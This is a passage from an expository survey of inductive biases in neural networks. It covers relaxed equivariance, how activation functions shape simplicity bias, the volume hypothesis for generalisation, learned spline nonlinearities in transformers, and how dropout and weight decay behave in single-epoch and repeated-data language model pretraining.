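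With augmentation, the share of the network's answers that stayed the same after a quarter turn of the image rose from 66% to 90%. Augmentation had much less effect on the network's internal features. Hölzl and colleagues measured how well a linear rule could predict the features of a turned image from those of the original. The rule explained 28% of the variation in the ordinary network, 37% in the augmented one and 96% in the equivariant one. The augmented network had mostly learned to give the same answer without representing orientation in an orderly way.

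Although the equivariant network had fewer parameters, its first implementation, once trained, processed fewer than half as many images per second as the ordinary network. The equivariant network reached the same speed only after further engineering.

### Symmetries that hold only in part

Many symmetries are only approximate. A photograph has edges, for example, so shifting it moves part of the scene out of view. Building in even an exact symmetry can make training harder, because the constraint may leave gradient descent stuck at a point that an unconstrained network could escape.

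Michaeli and colleagues therefore relax the symmetry during training and restore it by the end. Their method gives the network an extra signal λp that doesn't transform with the input. For a three-dimensional object, this signal can be a fixed direction that stays the same when the object turns, so the network can respond differently to different orientations. The factor λ falls to zero during training, which leaves an exactly equivariant network. If each of L layers magnifies differences by at most M, the network's departure from equivariance is at most

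$$2\lambda M^L \lVert p\rVert,$$

where ‖p‖ is the size of the signal.

Earlier methods added unconstrained layers alongside the equivariant ones, then phased out the unconstrained layers. In VN-PointNet, a rotation-equivariant network for objects represented as sets of points, the unconstrained layers increased the number of parameters from 2 million to 9 million and the time per epoch from 28 to 98 seconds. Adding the signal to the input took one extra parameter and an extra 0.3 seconds per epoch.

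Michaeli and colleagues tested VN-PointNet on ModelNet40, a collection of objects in 40 categories, with random rotations in both training and testing. They repeated the test with less training data because relaxing the symmetry might have made the model less data-efficient. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training data used | Strict symmetry | Signal added to the coordinates | Signal as extra inputs |
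|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67.5 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| 75% | 64.5 | 77.2 | 75.5 |
| 25% | 48.6 | 55.1 | 53.1 |

Relaxation still helped when the networks were trained on a quarter of the data, although the larger of the two gains fell from 12.1 points to 6.5. With three quarters of the data, both relaxed networks beat the strict network trained on all of it. The method with unconstrained layers reached 74.0% on the full data. These are the best validation scores from any point in training, so they all somewhat overstate performance.

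Rotation may not be the constraint that mattered most. The signal in these runs varied with each point's place in the list, so it also broke the symmetry under reordering. With a signal that was the same for every point, and so broke only the rotation symmetry, the network scored just 69.4%. The gain also depended on the architecture. VN-DGCNN, a stronger network, scored 88.3% with strict symmetry and at most 88.6% with relaxation.

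Some methods keep the symmetry broken after training, which can help if new data have the same preferred orientation as the training data. In another test on ModelNet40, where the objects normally stand upright, a network with permanent access to a reference direction scored 88.0%, but only 14.8% when the objects were rotated without adjusting the reference. The strict version scored about 84% in both cases, and the temporarily relaxed version scored 84.6%.

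The difference is smaller when the symmetry is broken in the system itself. Michaeli and colleagues used simulated smoke plumes in which the sources and forces are symmetric under quarter turns, but buoyancy varies in strength with position. On new simulations, the forecasting error was 0.598 for a strictly equivariant network, 0.580 for one that stayed only approximately equivariant and 0.582 for one with temporary relaxation. The strict network's error varied by about 0.02 between runs, so it may not be worse than the other two.

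## Activation functions and the complexity of what a network learns

Activation functions are a non-relational bias because each acts on the single number a unit has computed, regardless of where that number came from. Their shape still has a large effect on which functions a network tends to learn.

### What the non-linearity adds

Suppose that one layer computes h = 2x + 1 and the next computes y = 3h + 4. Together they compute y = 6x + 7, which one layer could have done alone. The same holds for layers of any size, since

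$$\mathbf{W}_2(\mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_1) + \mathbf{b}_2 = (\mathbf{W}_2\mathbf{W}_1)\,\mathbf{x} + (\mathbf{W}_2\mathbf{b}_1 + \mathbf{b}_2).$$

If the first layer applies a ReLU, so that h = max(0, 2x + 1), and the second layer computes 3h + 4, the result is 4 for every x below −0.5 and 6x + 7 above it. The graph has a kink at x = −0.5, and more units give more kinks.

The GeLU, a common choice in transformers, multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z, which gives a smooth version of the ReLU. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The sine function oscillates indefinitely.

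| z | ReLU | GeLU | tanh | sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.995 | −0.141 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.762 | −0.841 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.762 | 0.841 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 0.995 | 0.141 |

The universal approximation theorem holds for all four functions, but they differ in how easily training arrives at one solution rather than another.

### Two ways to fill a gap

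A network with a single ReLU unit, max(0, x), fits the two training points y = 0 at x = 0 and y = 1 at x = 1, and predicts 0.5 halfway between them.

The sine unit sin(wx) fits both points if w is π/2, or about 1.57. It then rises smoothly and predicts 0.71 at the halfway point. It also fits them if w is 5π/2, or about 7.85, but then it reaches 1 at x = 0.2, falls to −1 at x = 0.6 and climbs back to 1 at x = 1, so it predicts −0.71 at the halfway point. Gradient descent with small steps finds the smooth solution if w starts at 1 and the oscillating one if w starts at 7.

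A large weight has no such effect on a ReLU unit, because max(0, 7x) is just 7 times max(0, x). The line gets steeper, and the next layer can undo the change by dividing by 7. A ReLU network can oscillate too, but here it needs three units:

$$y = 5\max(0, x) - 10\max(0, x - 0.2) + 10\max(0, x - 0.6).$$

This curve reaches 1, −1 and 1 at the same places as the fast sine wave, in straight lines, and few combinations of weights come close to it. (Beyond its last kink it continues as a straight line, while the sine unit keeps oscillating.)

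### Measuring simplicity

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a network to fit data with functions that vary little or slowly. To measure it, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, pick two training examples with different labels and move from one to the other in a straight line. For two photographs, this means fading gradually from one into the other. They record the network's output at M = 100 points along the way, subtract the straight line that joins the first and last outputs, and add up the changes in what remains:

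$$TV(f) = \mathbb{E}\sum_{m=1}^{M-1} |r_{m+1} - r_m|, \qquad r_m = f(x_m) - \big[(1-\lambda_m) f(x_1) + \lambda_m f(x_M)\big].$$

Here $\lambda_m$ runs from 0 to 1 along the path, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over 200 paths. This is the total variation of the function. A linear function scores 0, and higher scores mean more complex functions.

On the path from 0 to 1 in the example, the ReLU unit scores 0, the slow sine wave 0.42 and the fast one 4.85. The three-unit ReLU network scores 4.8, almost the same as the fast sine wave, because total variation depends only on the function, not on the network that computes it.

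One weakness of total variation is that the score grows tenfold if a network's outputs do, even though the function keeps the same shape. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) raise a similar objection in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*. Their alternative divides a network's sensitivity to coarse image patterns by its sensitivity to fine ones. They tested it on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, after making its ReLUs smoother, which should strengthen simplicity bias. In one version of CLIP, the ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42 with smoother ReLUs, while a score based on total variation stayed between 0.31 and 0.32. In a larger version, the ratio rose overall but not at every step.

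### Simplicity before training

A preference for simple functions could come from training or from the network itself. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, separated the two by studying networks that had never trained. They gave each network random weights, fed it every point of a two-dimensional grid and treated the outputs as a greyscale image. A simple function gives a smooth image, and a complex one gives something closer to noise. They measured complexity in three ways, which agreed closely:

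- the average frequency of the waves that make up the image, weighted by their strength;
- the average order of the polynomials that make it up;
- how poorly a standard algorithm compresses the list of outputs.

Almost every random ReLU network computed a simple function, however deep it was and however large its weights. GeLU networks behaved similarly, though complexity rose slightly with depth and weight size. In tanh and sine networks, complexity rose steeply with both. The number of units per layer made no difference. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low for every activation function.

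Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for any frequency. With random weights, its outputs looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but they describe it as practically useless.

The same preferences appeared after training. In one task, the network received several whole numbers from 0 to 15 and had to tell whether their sum fell in the lower part of a repeating cycle. The cycle was 10, 7 or 4 numbers long, and shorter cycles make the answer change more often. A ReLU network could fit the training data for all three cycles, but it generalised only with the longest. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions when a multiplier in front of the function had the right value. The best multiplier was larger for shorter cycles. However, some activation functions failed with every multiplier, so a suitable level of complexity isn't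 enough on its own.

The starting weights don't seem to cause the simplicity bias. When Teney and colleagues started a network with this bias from weights that already computed a complex function, training still didn't lead to a complex solution.

Transformers have similar biases. An untrained GPT-2 produces fairly repetitive sequences of tokens. Replacing its GeLUs with ReLUs made the sequences simpler, and replacing them with tanh or sine made them more complex.

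### Architecture or optimiser

These experiments show that architecture can produce a simplicity bias without any training. They don't establish how much this bias contributes to the success of trained networks, because gradient descent introduces biases too. For example, it tends to fit the slowly varying parts of a function first.

Researchers can remove gradient descent from the comparison by drawing random weights until a network fits the training data, a method called guess and check. In 2022, Chiang and colleagues reported that networks found this way generalise about as well as trained ones. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that don't. *Neural Redshift* adds that the result disappears for a network with no preferred frequency.

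Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, explain why ReLU networks might have this property. Suppose that a single ReLU unit explains the data, that the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and that the network has a second unit, a·max(0, cx + b), which it doesn't need. If b and b + c are both negative, the second unit outputs zero for every input, and a can have any value at all. With b and c drawn evenly between −1 and 1, this happens 37.5% of the time. A large network has many spare units, so a function that needs only a few units corresponds to an enormous number of weight settings. (A sine unit outputs zero for every input only at isolated settings of b and c, so the argument doesn't carry over.)

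They turned this idea into a bound. If a ReLU network of width w and depth d can reproduce the true function, and a larger network of width W and depth D is drawn at random from those that fit n examples, its probability of a wrong prediction is at most of the order

$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. With w = 5, d = 2, W = 100 and D = 10, the numerator is 10,000, while the larger network has more than 90,000 weights. The random draw makes no attempt to choose a simple network, and yet the bound improves when a simpler explanation exists.

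Madhow and Wang also allow m of the labels to be wrong, which adds a term of about Wdm/n and makes the guarantee much weaker. In the same example, wrong labels in 1% of the data add 2 to the bound, which makes it uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. They acknowledge that their learning rule is unrealistic, but it isolates the contribution of the architecture.

There is also good evidence that the optimiser helps generalisation. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) gave the first proof that guess and check can generalise worse than gradient descent. In their problem, the network has to reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements, and the rows of the true table are all combinations of a few patterns. As the network gets wider, guess and check gets worse, until it does no better than a random network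 that ignores the data.

The reason is easiest to see in a two-layer network with no activation function, where each entry of the table is a sum of random products, one for each hidden unit. In a very wide network, these sums are almost independent, so a network that happens to match some entries is no more likely to match the rest. Gradient descent does well at any width. Adding layers, unlike adding width, improves guess and check until it is perfect, at least in networks without an activation function.

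This result is compatible with Madhow and Wang's. The proof about width covers linear networks and networks with antisymmetric activations such as tanh and sine, but not ReLU networks. The bound in *Deep lifts* also gets worse as W grows, but only in proportion.

Experimental results also conflict. In experiments with at most 32 training examples, Peleg and Hein (2024) found that guess and check did worse than gradient descent. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used much more data and a different way of estimating volume, and their results mostly supported the volume hypothesis.

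Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They used small convolutional networks whose weights are all −1 or 1. To estimate how many of the networks that fit every training image reach each level of test accuracy, they used a random walk that flipped a few weights at a time and was biased towards accuracy levels it had visited less often. The table compares the most common test accuracy among those networks with the test accuracy after gradient descent, in per cent, for their basic network. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing.

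| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

Gradient descent was ahead in every case, but its lead shrank from 30.2 to 13.5 points on MNIST and from 27.1 to 9.1 points on Fashion-MNIST. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that architecture accounts for more of the result as the amount of data increases.

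The conclusion is less secure when we compare errors instead of accuracies. On MNIST, the typical random network made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. So although the architecture makes simple functions common, gradient descent still found networks clearly better than the typical one that fits the data, even with 600 images.

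### Learning the activation function

If the activation function controls the preference for simplicity, the best choice should depend on the task. Teney and colleagues tested this in 2025 by letting the data determine the shape of the function, on more than 20 datasets. They described it as a spline, a chain of straight segments joining about 50 points, whose heights can take any value. The method has two loops:

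1. An inner loop starts a network from random weights and trains it with the current activation function.
2. An outer loop measures the network's error on held-out data and adjusts the heights of the points to reduce it.

Each round uses new starting weights and a new division of the data, so the function doesn't specialise to one network. The function then stays fixed while a new network trains in the usual way. All the networks were fully connected, which kept other biases to a minimum.

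On four standard image classification datasets, the learned activation functions were hardly better than ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended very close to GeLU. When it started from a flat line, it found a wavelet (a short burst of waves) that worked about as well. This suggests that these tasks have more than one good activation function, and that ReLU is close to one of them.

However, image tasks differ in whether a simplicity bias helps. Chang and colleagues found that CLIP models with a stronger simplicity bias did better on out-of-distribution images, while more complex ones better resisted adversarial attacks, which are tiny image changes designed to cause mistakes.

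**Regression.** The same images were much harder to classify when the network had to output a single number, such as 3 for a picture of a three. A handwritten 3 can look much like an 8, but their outputs have to be five apart, so the network's output has to change sharply between similar images. The table gives the percentage accuracy of networks with four hidden layers, after rounding outputs to the nearest class. The last column gives the lowest accuracy with an activation function learned on one of the other three collections.

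| Images | ReLU | Function learned on the same images | Worst function from other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.7 | 79.7 | 57.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 73.9 | 75.1 | 73.0 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 42.9 | 54.1 | 39.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 16.1 | 22.6 | 18.2 |

The learned functions were more irregular than ReLU, and the networks that used them had higher total variation than ReLU networks. On SVHN, though, the two kinds of network differed in accuracy even at the same total variation, so something other than complexity also mattered.

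In the one case Teney and colleagues checked, choosing an activation function by its error on held-out data worked only slightly better than choosing it by its error on the training data. With one hidden layer on Fashion-MNIST, the function chosen on held-out data scored 57.2%, the one chosen on training data scored 56.7%, and ReLU scored 53.1%.

Neural networks often do worse than decision trees on tables that mix columns such as dates, prices and categories. In these tables, a small change in one column, such as from Friday to Saturday, can change the answer abruptly. On 16 such datasets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. Giving each column its own learned function before the first layer worked best and sometimes beat the trees. These networks drew sharp boundaries along single columns, as trees do.

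A simple function was enough for some tabular datasets. On these, the most accurate networks had low total variation, and ReLU did nearly as well as the learned activation functions.

A network learns a shortcut when it relies on a simple feature that happens to predict the label in training. Teney and colleagues joined a handwritten digit and a small photograph into one image, with both parts indicating the correct class. A ReLU network used only the digit, so its accuracy was no better than chance (10%) when the digit was random and only the photograph indicated the class. A different activation function could shift the network towards the photograph, but with long enough training it came to rely mainly on the digit again. The search for this activation function was also made easier by using held-out images in which only the photograph predicted the class.

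*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of when a network stops relying on a shortcut. It treats learning as an attempt to describe the labels in as few bits as possible, counting both the rule and the corrections it needs. Suppose a shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and needs 0.5 bits of correction per example, while a better rule takes 110 bits and needs 0.1. The better rule gives a shorter total description only when there are more than 250 examples. On a partly artificial benchmark, as the amount of data grew, the features that networks used changed in the order the theory predicts.

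In some arithmetic tasks, a network fits its training data early but begins to generalise to new examples only much later, a delay known as grokking. Teney and colleagues suggest that it comes from a mismatch between the task and the network's biases. One of their tasks was addition modulo 27, where 20 + 10 gives 3. A network with a learned activation function generalised about ten times sooner than one with ReLU, and the delay almost disappeared. The learned functions for modular addition looked like sine waves, which suit the task because a sine wave with a period of 27 has the same value at 30 as at 3.

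Over 22 tasks of this type, ReLU networks had an average accuracy of 19.9%. A single activation function learned on all the tasks together raised this to 61.5%. Much of the benefit carried over between tasks, since functions learned on just one task averaged 54.0% across the whole set. But some of the networks with learned functions lost accuracy again when training continued, while the ReLU networks that had learned to generalise did not.

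### Replacing the non-linearities in a transformer

A transformer has two main kinds of non-linearity: the GeLUs in its small fully connected networks and the softmax in attention. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, replaced both with splines. Their attention weights are

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\phi(\mathbf{q}_i)\cdot\phi(\mathbf{k}_j)}{\sum_l \phi(\mathbf{q}_i)\cdot\phi(\mathbf{k}_l)},$$

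where φ is a learned function that acts on every number in the query and the key.

Replacing the softmax changes a rule about relations, whereas replacing the GeLU changes a non-relational bias. In the earlier example of "dog bites man", the softmax gave "bites" weights of 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245 on the three words. If φ were a ReLU, the weights would be 0.667, 0 and 0.333, and the attention output for "bites" would no longer include its own value. The softmax can make a weight very small but never zero, so the choice of φ affects which elements interact.

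Several networks shared the same splines, which were trained at the same time as the networks' weights but on a separate part of the data. The splines then stayed fixed while new networks trained from scratch. On the addition of four-digit numbers and on nested arithmetic such as (2 − (6 − 1)) × 3 modulo 7, the new networks converged two to three times faster than standard transformers. Their results also varied less between random starting weights.

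The gains were specific to each task. A transformer with splines from one algorithmic task often did worse than a standard one on another, except where the tasks were closely related, such as addition with the digits in normal and reversed order. Transfer was good among the 22 tasks of 2025, perhaps because they all combined two symbols by a fixed rule, whereas the transformer tasks ranged from balancing brackets to finding an item in a list.

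Teney and colleagues also tested transformers on copying sequences longer than those in training, a task that a standard transformer fails completely. Splines improved on an existing remedy, a different way of encoding position, but didn't solve the problem. They trained the weights on sequences of up to 10 tokens and the splines on sequences of up to 15, so the design used some information about longer sequences.

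On text and code, the gains were small, but they carried over between datasets. In one test, the researchers learned a spline on a two-layer model and reused it in deeper ones. All the models used ordinary softmax attention. The table gives the validation loss (lower is better) on FineWeb, a large collection of web text.

| Function in the fully connected layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers |
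|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear) | 4.05 | 3.94 | 3.89 |
| ReLU | 3.87 | 3.78 | 3.72 |
| GeLU | 3.87 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Learned spline | 3.82 | 3.72 | 3.68 |

With 12 layers, adding a ReLU or GeLU lowered the loss by 0.17, and the learned spline lowered it by another 0.04. The spline was slow to compute, so training took almost three times as long as with ReLU. A polynomial that closely followed the spline reached a loss of 3.69 in about the same time as ReLU. Computer code benefited more than ordinary text, perhaps because it has more in common with the algorithmic tasks.

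Most of the improvement came from replacing the GeLU. On text, learned replacements for the softmax barely matched the original or did worse, and one that started as an exact copy of it hardly changed during training. This could mean the softmax is already close to a good solution for language. But the attention splines were hard to optimise, so better replacements may exist that this method couldn't find.

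## Dropout and weight decay

Dropout and weight decay are regularisers, methods for reducing overfitting. A network overfits when it learns accidental features of its training examples and so does worse on new ones. Like activation functions, both methods are non-relational biases that work in almost any architecture.

### The two procedures

Weight decay changes how gradient descent updates each weight w. With a learning rate η and a decay strength λ, the update is

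$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} + \lambda w\right) = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where L is the loss. Besides taking the usual gradient step, the update multiplies the weight by a number slightly below 1. If η and λ are both 0.1, a weight of 2 shrinks to 1.98. A weight that doesn't help to lower the loss fades away, while a useful one settles where the gradient balances the shrinkage. In plain gradient descent, this amounts to adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum w^2$ to the loss. (It works differently in layers with normalisation, which cancels changes in the overall size of the weights.)

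Dropout changes the network itself during training. For each training example, it works as follows:

1. Set each unit's output to zero with probability p, independently of the other units.
2. Divide the outputs of the surviving units by 1 − p. With p = 0.5, an output of 3 becomes either 0 or 6, so its average is still 3.
3. Compute the loss and the gradient with this thinned network, and update the weights.
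4. Restore all the units and draw a new random selection for the next example.

After training, the network uses all its units. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, rescaled the weights at this point instead of rescaling the kept units during training. They multiplied the trained weights by the probability of keeping a unit. They describe the resulting network as an approximate average of all the thinned networks that dropping units can produce. A network with 20 units has more than a million of these.

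"Dropout: A Simple Way to Prevent Neural Networks from Overfitting" explains the purpose of dropout with an analogy. Ten conspiracies of five people each are probably a better way to cause havoc than one conspiracy of fifty, because all fifty have to play their parts correctly. If each person has a 95% chance of doing so, a plot of fifty succeeds 8% of the time and a plot of five succeeds 77% of the time. Similarly, a group of units that must all respond correctly may work on the training examples and fail on new ones.

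On handwritten digits, the best earlier fully connected network without dropout or pre-training on unlabelled images had an error rate of 1.60%. A network with dropout and the same type of activation function had an error rate of 1.35%. Switching to ReLUs, limiting the size of each unit's incoming weights and using much wider layers lowered the error to 0.95%. That network had more than 65 million parameters and was trained on only 60,000 images. Both dropout networks were larger than the earlier one, so dropout may not account for the whole improvement.

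### The penalty that dropout adds

In linear regression, the effect of dropout has an exact formula. The model predicts $\sum_j w_j x_j$, and dropout acts on the input features. It replaces $x_j$ with $\tilde{x}_j$, which is 0 with probability p and $x_j/(1-p)$ otherwise. The mean of $\tilde{x}_j$ is still $x_j$, and its variance is

$$(1-p)\left(\frac{x_j}{1-p}\right)^2 - x_j^2 = \frac{p}{1-p}\,x_j^2.$$

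The average squared error of a noisy prediction is the squared error of its mean plus its variance. Since dropout treats the features independently, their variances add up:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big(y - \sum_j w_j\tilde{x}_j\Big)^2 = \Big(y - \sum_j w_j x_j\Big)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2 x_j^2.$$

Summing over all training examples, numbered by i, gives the total penalty:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2 \sum_i x_{ij}^2.$$

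Dropout therefore acts like weight decay whose strength for each feature depends on how large the feature is and how often it appears. In *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) derived a penalty of this form for a wider family of models. The penalty doesn't depend on the labels, so they could also estimate it from unlabelled documents, which improved their text classifiers.

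**Duplicated features.** If two features always equal 1 and the target is 2, the weights (1, 1) and (2, 0) both predict it perfectly without dropout. With p = 0.5, each feature is either 0 or 2. The weights (1, 1) then predict 0, 2, 2 or 4 with equal probability, for an average squared error of 2. The weights (2, 0) predict 0 or 4, for an average of 4. Spreading the weight over both copies halves the penalty because both are seldom dropped together. It also halves the ordinary weight decay penalty, since 1² + 1² is half of 2² + 0².

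Dropout and weight decay differ when one feature is rare. Suppose that 96 out of 100 documents contain one word and the other four contain another. Each word has a feature that is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't, with a true weight of 2. With p = 0.5, dropout's penalty on the true weights is 4 × 96 = 384 for the common word and 4 × 4 = 16 for the rare one. A weight decay penalty of 4w² is 16 for either word.

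However, weight decay shrinks the rare word's weight more, because only four documents support it. Minimising the total squared error plus 4w² gives a weight of 2 × 96/(96 + 4) = 1.92 for the common word and 2 × 4/(4 + 4) = 1 for the rare one. Dropout's penalty grows in proportion to the number of documents containing the word, so it shrinks both weights by the same proportion, to 1.6 when p = 0.2.

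Weight decay assumes that a good solution has small weights, and it applies the same penalty coefficient to every weight, however often its feature occurs. Dropout assumes that a good solution still works when some of its inputs are missing, which is reasonable if the evidence is redundant. For example, a long film review usually contains many signs of the reviewer's opinion. But removing "not" from "not good" reverses the meaning, and no other word supplies the lost information.

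Dropout favours rare features more strongly in models that predict probabilities. In logistic regression, the penalty on each example is multiplied by approximately q(1 − q), where q is the predicted probability of one of the two classes. This factor is 0.25 at q = 0.5 and about 0.05 at q = 0.95. A rare feature can therefore keep a large weight with little penalty if the model is confident whenever the feature appears.

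Wager and colleagues tested this with simulated data containing 50 useful features, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless features that were always active. After training on 75 examples, logistic regression with dropout correctly classified 73% of new examples in which a useful feature was active, compared with 66% for logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights. Over all new examples, the scores were 55% and 53%, because most examples contained little or no useful information. The researchers had scaled the features to the same expected size, so the difference came from the confidence factor and not just from the separate strengths.

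The exact formula doesn't apply to deep networks, where dropout also affects hidden units, so Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, estimate the effect from trained networks. Dropout usually leaves a network at a point where the gradient of the ordinary loss isn't zero, so they look for the penalty whose gradient would cancel it. They find that dropout acts like a penalty on squared weights in deep networks too, but its strength varies with the drop rate and the architecture.

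### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) cast doubt on how much such penalties explain generalisation. They replaced the labels of training images with random ones, so that a picture of a cat might be labelled a truck, and trained standard networks on these images with the same settings as before. The table gives CIFAR-10 results in per cent. The first four columns of figures give test accuracy with the true labels, and the last gives training accuracy with random labels and no regularisers.

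| Network | No regulariser | Weight decay | Augmentation | Both | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 85.75 | 86.03 | 89.31 | 89.05 | 100.0 |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 76.07 | 77.36 | 79.66 | 81.22 | 99.82 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 52.39 | 53.35 | – | – | 100.0 |

When trained on random labels, the networks memorised almost all of them, and their test accuracy was about 10%, no better than guessing. When trained on true labels, they generalised quite well without any regulariser. Weight decay changed their accuracy by less than two percentage points, far less than the difference between architectures.

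Zhang and colleagues found that dropout and weight decay didn't reliably prevent networks from memorising random labels. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes, an Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels without regularisers and about 90% with dropout and weight decay. On CIFAR-10, a smaller Inception network and the fully connected networks still fitted all the random labels with weight decay, but AlexNet did not. They concluded that explicit regularisation can help but is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good generalisation.

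*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that the experiment counts against one explanation of generalisation, that the networks can in effect learn only simple functions. If that were true, training error would have been high with random labels, but the error was high only on test images. The networks may still tend to learn simple functions. Like the penalised cubic fitted to three points, a network can have enough capacity to fit random labels and still find a simpler solution when the labels are real.

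The conclusion about regularisers is also limited because Zhang and colleagues used the networks' usual regularisers without searching for the best strength. In later experiments with language models, the usual strength was often much too low.

### Training on each example once

Large language models are often trained on each text only once, so memorising one batch does little to lower the loss on the next. That leaves little overfitting for a regulariser to prevent, while dropout still adds noise and disables part of the network at every step. Drop rates have fallen from 0.5 in the original work to 0.1 in BERT and GPT-2, and the LLaMA paper reports no use of dropout.

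Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether dropout should be left out when a language model is trained for a single epoch. They trained BERT, which fills in hidden words, and 160-million- and 1.4-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, which predicts the next token, from scratch with drop rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. They also tried "early dropout", which is switched off after the first 35% of training. Other researchers had proposed this schedule to help models that underfit.

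The models without dropout did best on every measure:

- They had the lowest loss on held-out text.
- The Pythia models without dropout scored higher on BLiMP, the test of grammar.
- After further training on each task, BERT without dropout was better at answering questions about a passage and slightly better at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Early dropout was also worse than none. At 1.4 billion parameters, the model learned more slowly and less steadily with a dropout rate of 0.15 than without dropout, and a rate of 0.3 did more harm. Because the harm grew with the rate, dropout itself is more likely to have caused the difference.

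Liu and colleagues also tried to change facts stored in the BERT models. One editing method worked better on models trained without dropout, and another worked equally well with or without it. They suggest that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit has to reach all of them. That would be the same spreading of weight as in the duplicated-features example, but they didn't look for the copies directly.

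Evidence on weight decay is similar. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* that it brought little benefit over one epoch but helped in long runs that repeated the data. It also kept the weights from growing too large for low-precision arithmetic, which can be a reason to use it even when overfitting isn't a concern.

### Repeating a small corpus

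Repeating training data is becoming more important because computing power is growing faster than the supply of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how to train the best possible model on a fixed 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. They judged each model by its loss on new text.

With the usual weight decay of 0.1, training on the same text repeatedly helped at first, but the loss rose again after too many epochs. Larger models didn't solve the problem, since one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million even when each was trained for its best number of epochs.

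They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of epochs together until no change to any one of them improved the result. The best settings for weight decay were far above the usual value:

| Parameters | Epochs | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 |

With these settings, larger models were always better. The loss closely followed the formula

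$$3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}},$$

where N is the number of parameters in billions. An infinitely large model would therefore reach 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best result with the usual weight decay. Kim and colleagues estimate that the usual recipe would need 2.29 times as much text to reach 3.43. Part of this figure is extrapolation, but the tuned model with 1.4 billion parameters already matched the usual recipe on 2.09 times as much text. The advantage was still about twofold in their largest test, with 1.6 billion tokens.

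The best weight decay also depended on how the trained models were used. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the loss further, and large groups did better when each member was trained with about half the weight decay and twice as many epochs. Each member overfitted more, but averaging can cancel errors that the members don't share.

Dropout can also help when a model trains on the same data many times. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained a model with 600 million parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. With a weight decay of 0.1 and no dropout, its loss on new text began to rise after about 28 epochs, and its final average accuracy on six language tests was 46.83%. Raising weight decay to 0.5 increased this accuracy to 49.95%, and dropout at a rate of 0.1 in the fully connected layers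 increased it to 51.30%.

That is one of the drop rates that Liu and colleagues found harmful when training for a single epoch. The two studies used different models and data, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but dropout had opposite effects in them. Its placement also mattered. A rate of 0.1 on the attention weights stopped the loss from rising but hardly improved the test scores, and a rate of 0.5 in the fully connected layers was too high.

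### Diffusion models, masking and augmentation

Diffusion language models seemed to offer another way to learn from repeated text. An ordinary language model predicts each token from the tokens before it, while a diffusion model learns to restore tokens masked anywhere in a passage. The masked share varies at random, so training rarely repeats exactly the same problem. In earlier comparisons, diffusion models had learned more from repeated data than ordinary models.

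Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, suspected that the ordinary models just needed more weight decay. They trained both kinds on 100 million unique tokens. The table gives the loss on new text for three model sizes.

| Model and weight decay | 140 million parameters | 257 million | 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
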